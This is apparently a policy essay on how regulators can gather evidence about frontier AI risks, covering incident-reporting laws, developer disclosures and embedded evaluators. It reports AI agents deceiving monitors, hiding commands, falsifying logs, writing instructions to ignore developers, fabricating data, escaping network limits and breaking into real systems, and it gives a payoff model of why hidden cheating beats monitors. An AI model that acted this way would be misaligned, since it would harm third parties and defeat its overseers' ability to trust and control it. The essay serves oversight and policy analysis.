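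California may come to rely less on its compute threshold. In November 2026, an expert-advised state review recommended baseline standards for every AI company and independent testing during training. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these as proposals, so for now the 10^26 threshold still determines which developers SB 53 covers.

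### Finding an undeclared model

Compute records are most useful for finding a model that a developer should have declared. The AI Office could compare its notifications with public evidence of who is building large data centres. If a company known to train its own models had run 100,000 chips for six months without notifying the Office of any model, the Office would have good reason to ask why. Even a small share of those chips would have been enough to cross the EU's compute threshold. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a model that seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk.

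The explanation could be innocent. The company might rent most of its chips to other firms, use them to serve customers or run hundreds of small experiments. It might also not plan to sell the model in Europe, in which case the AI Act may not apply. The Office should therefore first ask only for a list of training runs above a stated size, with dates and the company's own estimate of each one's size. The company should already have these figures, because it had to reserve the chips in advance, and the Office could check them against cloud bills.

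A missed notification would be a breach, but it would not show that the model was dangerous. High compute gives officials some reason to expect a capable model and to examine it before other models. It gives them no reason to suspect that the model has a dangerous propensity or weak safeguards, so if they suspect either one, they need other evidence as well.

A low compute estimate should not reassure a regulator, because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have advanced the frontier. If an employee or a victim reports that a small model is dangerous, the regulator should not dismiss the report just because the model took little compute to train.

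## Companies' incident reports and published tests

A developer could answer in an afternoon many questions that take outsiders months. It knows how much compute a model took to train, how the model did in tests and whether the agents posting on a German wiki were its own. Supporters of mandatory reporting conclude that the law should require developers to report without being asked. Officials would otherwise need evidence before they could ask for more, but they need no grounds to receive a report. The duty can cover models that no customer has used. A good report includes dates and model names, which officials can check against the company's logs.

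The weakness is that the company decides what to write, and also whether the event is one that the law covers at all.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

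Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results. The Act's whistleblower chapter, which FindLaw reproduces, also counts damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

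Only the deception clause covers near misses. The others apply after somebody or something has come to harm.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, uses most of California's definition of an incident but allows much less time to report one. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

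| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | The four kinds above | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Close to California's list |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
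| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face breach

As Goyal and colleagues note, the Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report. It fell outside the definition. Neither company has reported that OpenAI's agents stole or altered a model's weights. Nobody died or was hurt, so the loss-of-control clause does not apply. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human direction, a kind of conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, but the harm at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

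The deception clause is more open to argument. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit those transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. It could also invoke the clause's exception for evaluations, since everything happened during one. However, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack software, not whether they would doctor records. A regulator could therefore argue that the exception does not apply. The regulator would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI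 has helped that case by calling the breach a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Lawmakers had considered broader wording. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar clause, but later amendments removed it. The breach would probably have met either test. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law.

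OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The gap also matters outside California, because New York has already copied much of the definition, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

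### Misalignment or security breach

Whether a company has to report an incident can depend on how the company classifies it. OpenAI signed the EU's Code, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category. The agents did not have to break in, and the main known harm was the operator's lost time.

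If OpenAI had classed the incident as a security breach because its agents had got round the company's own restrictions, the Code would have given it five days to report it. If it classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it had no deadline. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), although it did send the European Commission an incident report at some point.

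How a company classifies an incident also affects what it notices. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code. At about the same time, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board inside Artifactory, the company's store of software packages. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, treating the problem as an outage caused by a security flaw. Its staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system and resumed the tests. OpenAI admits that the people in charge did not understand that agents had been sending each other messages. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board, and within days they had got into Hugging Face's systems.

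It is hard to say when OpenAI "discovered" the problem, as SB 53 uses the word, because one team had seen the messages and another was handling the outage. New York's 2025 bill addressed this by also starting the reporting period when a developer learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A company therefore could not wait for its managers to agree on what the facts meant.

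A law could avoid much of the argument about labels by listing events that staff can recognise without knowing the cause, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. This definition would cover both the message board and the wiki. It would also produce many trivial reports, so officials would need a short form for minor cases.

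### What Anthropic found when it looked

The best argument for relying on developers is that Anthropic found three break-ins that nobody else is known to have noticed. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had played a role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. It notified them on 27 July, and the first two it reached had not detected anything. It published its account on 30 July.

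Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an outsider repeating the same tests would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such break-in.

Each test told Claude to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models involved behaved rather differently:

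- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python language. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. Claude had considered early on that this might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
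- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

This is enough for a regulator to request the six transcripts by model and date, and Anthropic could hardly claim not to know which ones the regulator meant. The disclosure shows that the models could break into poorly protected systems. It is weaker evidence of a dangerous propensity, because Anthropic had told Claude to attack and had told it that nothing was real. Opus 4.7's decision to continue is the most worrying detail.

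Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model. That may be right, but it is also the more flattering description. A developer that took this view would have nothing to report under a rule that covered only misalignment. Officials should therefore trust the facts in a company's report more than its classification of them. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and could check the account against them.

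The case also shows a limit of the argument from superior knowledge. Anthropic had the transcripts for up to three months without knowing what was in them, and Irregular did not know about the open connection. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that provider disclosure duties work poorly when several firms share responsibility. If the law requires only the developer to report, a testing firm that finds a break-in first can leave the matter to its client.

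### OpenAI's promise to disclose

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such behaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects these to be mostly complex cases involving third parties. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

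The short deadlines therefore cover the cases that matter least to outsiders. The Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI may publish an early notice in such cases, but it has not committed to doing so, and it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore messages from developers into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the figures it was looking for and made up earnings data. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking, once in October and once in January. The public learned of the October upload about 11 months later.

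A regulator would want early warnings like these, but SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The instructions to ignore developers come closest to falling under the law's deception clause, but OpenAI could argue that they did not materially increase a catastrophic risk. Four days after OpenAI published the framework, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. Hochberg notes that the company then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. The law does not cover the agent's actions either, unless somebody was hurt or the deception clause applies.

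A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the plan in Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader laws. OpenAI can change its framework whenever it likes, but outsiders can hold it to a published deadline. For example, if an incident from March emerges in June, a regulator can ask which track the incident was on.

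### Published tests as a second kind of report

Developers also publish test results about their own models, usually in a system card. A bad result is close to an admission, and a regulator can cite it without further proof. Companies seldom have reason to invent a bad result, although claiming that a model is dangerously good at something can advertise the product.

This doubt arose over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch estimated that the model reached this level about seven months earlier than the trend predicted. But the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

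A regulator with no access to the model could have used this review, which came from a group other than the developer. It gave reasonable grounds to suspect one dangerous capability and showed which part of the claim needed more evidence. An official could have asked Anthropic for its results on finding flaws, instead of for everything it had on cybersecurity. But a review of public evidence depends on the quality of what people have published, and this one covered what the model could do, not whether it would attack anyone unasked.

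Outsiders cannot check some published results. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement, because the main model in the breach was internal. If the result is correct, the danger lies mainly in the stripped-down versions that employees test, and a regulator who examined only ChatGPT would miss most of it.

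The same report contains a more troubling finding from OpenAI's search of the records of a training run that contributed to the model. Agents increasingly probed their surroundings and exchanged unauthorised messages as training went on. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Only the developer could have produced these figures. A regulator could usefully ask any other developer whether misbehaviour rises during its training runs and how many of its tests contain tasks that may be impossible.

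Companies choose which tests to publish, so officials should compare each system card with the previous one. If a company drops a test with a poor result from the next card, it may have been replacing an outdated test, but it should be able to supply the missing result.

### The incentive to look less

The main objection to using companies' reports and tests as grounds for suspicion is that it penalizes companies for being honest. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and later received an information request from the AI Office. A rival that never searched has nothing to report and attracts no questions. If officials punish companies for what they disclose, companies may keep fewer records, run fewer checks and describe incidents more vaguely.

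Hochberg analyses a similar problem in the training of AI models. In his mathematical model, an agent earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task. It can cheat openly at cost k, or pay a further cost c to hide the cheating. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with the lower probability d_K, and the agent loses the reward if the monitor catches it. The average payoffs are:

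open cheating = 1 − d_O − k

hidden cheating = 1 − d_K − k − c

Hidden cheating therefore earns a higher net reward than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c. Suppose, with invented figures, that both costs are 0.05 and that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. The net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for hidden cheating. On a task that the agent cannot solve honestly, and where giving up earns nothing, it will learn to hide its cheating unless the monitor catches more than 90% of hidden cheating. When the agent learns to hide, the number of alarms falls, and the developer may think that the penalty has worked.

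Companies are not models in training, but the same kind of sum applies to them. Let R be the cost to a company of reporting an incident, including fines and bad publicity. Let d be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and S the extra penalty for having hidden it. Silence then costs d × (R + S) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if:

S > R × (1 − d)/d

If a report costs $10 million, the extra penalty has to exceed $40 million when the chance of exposure is 20%, or $10 million when the chance is 50%.

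The evidence that penalties increase concealment is mixed, even for AI models. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers had rewarded coding models for passing visible tests and penalised signs of deception. In 75 of the 119 runs that looked clean to the monitor, the model passed the visible tests much more often than the full set, which included hidden tests, so a clean record was a poor guide to the quality of the work. But the largest gaps between the two pass rates became rarer as the penalty rose, appearing in 53% of runs with the lightest penalty, 34% with the middle one and 14% with the heaviest, compared with 72% of 29 similar runs with no penalty. Hochberg accepts that these data do not show that penalties increased concealment.

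Staying silent about an incident is also riskier for a company than for a model, because employees may talk, victims keep records, and a cover-up can damage the company's reputation more than the original incident. But a company's managers can plan ahead, and they can decide not to look for incidents.

### Penalties for silence, confidentiality and leniency

One response is to penalize failing to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself. The European maximum penalty may be large enough for this, but California's maximum of $1 million is too small, since Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A penalty for failing to report also does nothing about a company that avoids finding incidents, because the duty to report begins with discovery. The law would have to require developers to keep their logs and search them. Anthropic identified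 its three incidents within two days of starting its search, so searching regularly does not seem unreasonably burdensome.

Confidential reporting lowers R instead. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary with names removed. A company can therefore report an embarrassing incident without immediate press coverage.

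However, outsiders can't follow up on a confidential report. Volunteers found agents' traces on many more websites because the researchers who discovered the German wiki had published their data. SB 53 partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too, but the Office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. If it ignores the public's reports, it will depend on the companies' accounts.

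Aviation offers a model for leniency. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty unless the mistake was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. NASA is easier to trust because it has no power to punish anyone. Without such arrangements, people often keep quiet. Hochberg cites a 2000 review estimating that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

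Leniency for prompt reporting and penalties for silence work better together than either does alone. In the earlier example, suppose that prompt reporting halves the cost of a report to $5 million, while a company that hides the incident still faces the full $10 million if caught. The extra penalty for silence then needs to exceed only $15 million instead of $40 million.

Aviation has thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so removing names from reports would do little to hide who filed them. Aviation's leniency also excludes accidents, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Claude reached look more like accidents than near misses. A sensible rule for AI might waive fines for a company that reports within days, preserves its logs and helps the victims, while leaving the regulator free to investigate the model. The waiver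 would not apply to a company that had known for weeks and waited for journalists to find out.

Officials can also test whether leniency is making companies more honest. Hochberg suggests checking a training monitor against a second monitor that isn't used in training, because a gap between the two may reveal hidden cheating. A regulator could similarly compare a company's reports with those from victims, employees and outside researchers. If the company's reports stop while the others continue, the company probably hasn't become safer.

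## Standing access instead of suspicion

A regulator that waits for evidence depends on companies, which may stop looking for incidents, and on victims, who may mistake an AI agent for a spammer. Supporters of standing access would place officials or independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. This would also remove some of the penalty for reporting an incident, because the report would not trigger an inspection that a less forthcoming rival avoids.

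Apollo, the firm that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, argues for standing access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An outsider cannot learn about these procedures by prompting the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

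However, OpenAI's employees had better access than any evaluator is likely to get, and they still missed the warnings in May and June. Evaluators would have helped only if they had seen the same alerts and taken them more seriously. They might have done so, because they would have had no stake in finishing the test.

### Embedded evaluators

The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on each frontier company to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares the team to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei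 Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside a separate requirement for testing and auditing.

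Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at Anthropic, but that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator would find that second judgment useful, and no outsider could have reached it with an ordinary account.

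The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions, which were unflattering, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown.

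Anthropic therefore allowed an unwelcome finding to be published but kept readers from checking most of the reasoning behind it. METR still listed important evidence that it could not discuss. A regulator with the power to demand documents could use that list to identify what is missing from a company's file and request it.

### Audits required by law

The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits compulsory in the United States. The bill, H.R. 9925, was announced on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and its backers include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

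The bill's sponsors drew it from a much larger one, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the larger bill would have required audits of the leading developers every six months but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

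A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In late August, one Democratic congressman was pressing for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But as of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

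Periodic audits are much less likely than embedded evaluators to catch a problem while it is happening. Suppose auditors had visited OpenAI for one day every six months, on a date unrelated to events. A message board was first seen internally around 26 May, and the agents took over Hugging Face servers about 46 days later, on 11 July. The chance of a visit in that period is 46/182, or about 25%. On 8 July, three days before the takeover, the agents set up the main message board used in the attack. The chance of a visit between those two events is below 2%.

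Auditors can also find old problems if the company has kept the records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time and independent verification. For AI agents, this would mean storing transcripts and network logs for at least the time between audits.

Who picks the auditor also matters. In June, Anthropic proposed that large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. The aim, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient auditor.

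### Testing by invitation

Government testers already have some access to models, mostly because companies agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI tests models before release, and JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that it may receive versions with weaker safeguards or none. Those versions would let officials measure dangerous capabilities that safeguards hide in the public product.

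The White House has since added a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It planned to share the details only with participating companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so the public cannot judge how thorough the reviews are. In September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

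Testing agreements do not settle what officials may do about a bad result. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government cited a way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

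The European Commission had even less information about Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted the model that April. It held "four to five meetings" with the company without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not tell reporters whether it had formally requested access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work.

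The Commission had grounds for concern, since Anthropic itself had announced the leap in hacking ability, but it could not require access because the AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until August. It had to rely on goodwill, so it got access to the model whose maker was keen to share, which was not necessarily the model it most needed to examine.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed example of invited access is the investigation that followed the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven questions that they had agreed with the company:

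1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A regulator worried about a dangerous propensity would want to know all three. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, although the agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date.

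The researchers planned to stay for two days. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and the company invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a much worse account.

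The researchers could check how complete the larger collection was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part anyway. That is far better evidence of a dangerous propensity than anything in Hugging Face's log.

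The researchers could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own staff. Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had falsified parts of them. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, to do much of the analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them.

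OpenAI used its redaction rights to limit the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they mention in the text.

They defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. They write that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming, and that the company gave them about $400,000 worth of computing credits but no payment. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and redacting it, though they stand by their conclusions.

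Critics replied that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could decline to invite the same people next time. They wanted something closer to an air accident inquiry, in which the investigators have legal powers and the airline does not edit the report. Others thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

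Events soon supported the complaint about scope. The researchers published on 26 August without addressing whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. Nine days later, news broke of the German wiki, which OpenAI officials had reportedly known about for weeks. A regulator could rely on the investigation for what happened in those few days in July, but not as evidence that nothing else had gone wrong.

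### Objections to routine inspection

Money is probably the least serious obstacle for the largest companies. The $400,000 in credits is tiny compared with the billions Anthropic spends on compute. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller developers, which is a good reason to vary the duties by size, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding. Few people outside the AI companies can judge whether a training process is going wrong, and the companies compete to hire them. If METR needs six people for Anthropic, it will need several times as many to cover the other leading developers. If a law required evaluators at all of them at once, the posts might go to people who could follow a checklist but would not recognise an unfamiliar problem.

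Each additional person with access gives thieves another way to steal a model's weights, which would let a criminal run the model without safeguards. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic, instead of taking copies away. But a group that works inside several competing companies will still learn secrets that each wants to keep from the others, so companies will press for redactions.

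The evaluators may also grow too close to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is understaffed, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

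This criticism most weakens the comparison with banks, because bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot dismiss them. Even those powers do not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An assignment system like the one Anthropic proposed would make evaluators less dependent on the company, and a law could forbid companies from dismissing them. METR's November findings suggest that an invited evaluator can still publish unwelcome results, but they are only the first findings from a new arrangement.

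Finally, many lawyers and civil libertarians believe the state should have a reason before it intrudes on anyone. Evaluators with employee-like access may read the messages of staff who have done nothing wrong. Requiring officials to give a reason also lets a court check whether they are pursuing a danger or punishing a company that has annoyed the government.

Supporters reply that inspecting every company on the same terms leaves less room for favouritism than choosing targets, and that American courts already allow inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries. If small incidents come before large ones, a regulator can wait for a sign of trouble and then investigate. In 2026 smaller incidents did come first, but outsiders took months to trace most of them to OpenAI. A regulator that cannot count on having that much time has a strong case for routine access to the few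 developers whose models could do the most harm.

### Developers outside the scheme

Routine access would not cover every developer. A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, and a law aimed at the largest developers will miss a small one that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Someone may also download a model's weights, remove its safeguards and run it on rented chips. The regulator might not know about such a developer until an employee or a victim reported it, and would then need a for-cause power to demand documents or examine the model.

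It would need the same power over companies inside the scheme, because evaluators see only the projects they know about, and a company could run another elsewhere. Evaluators also cannot order anyone to stop. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. He argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop a system would be based.

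A law could connect the two approaches by requiring evaluators to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, without first clearing the wording with the company. Such a report would usually give reasonable grounds for a for-cause investigation, because the evaluators would have seen the system and could say which records to request. The regulator should also ask why if a company ends its evaluators' access during an assessment. The reason may be innocent, such as a security breach on the evaluators' side, but the evaluators could tell the regulator what they had been about to examine.

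## How much suspicion European law requires

Europe's AI Act sets a separate condition for each regulatory power rather than one general standard of suspicion, and the conditions for the early powers are easy to meet. The European Commission holds these powers and exercises them through its AI Office. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, a status the Act mostly presumes from the amount of compute used in training.

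| Step | Condition in the law | Does the law ask for evidence against the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The information is necessary to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluation of compliance | Replies to information requests are insufficient | No |
| Evaluation of systemic risk | Officials are investigating a systemic risk at EU level | No |
| Order to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Yes, from the evaluation |
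| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Not stated |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie breach | Yes, enough for a provisional finding |

### From documents to recall

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand a developer's safety documentation, or any other information it needs to assess compliance, and does not mention suspicion. The request must state its purpose and specify what the developer must supply. Courts can enforce such requirements. In 2016 the European Court of Justice annulled competition-law information requests to several cement makers because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

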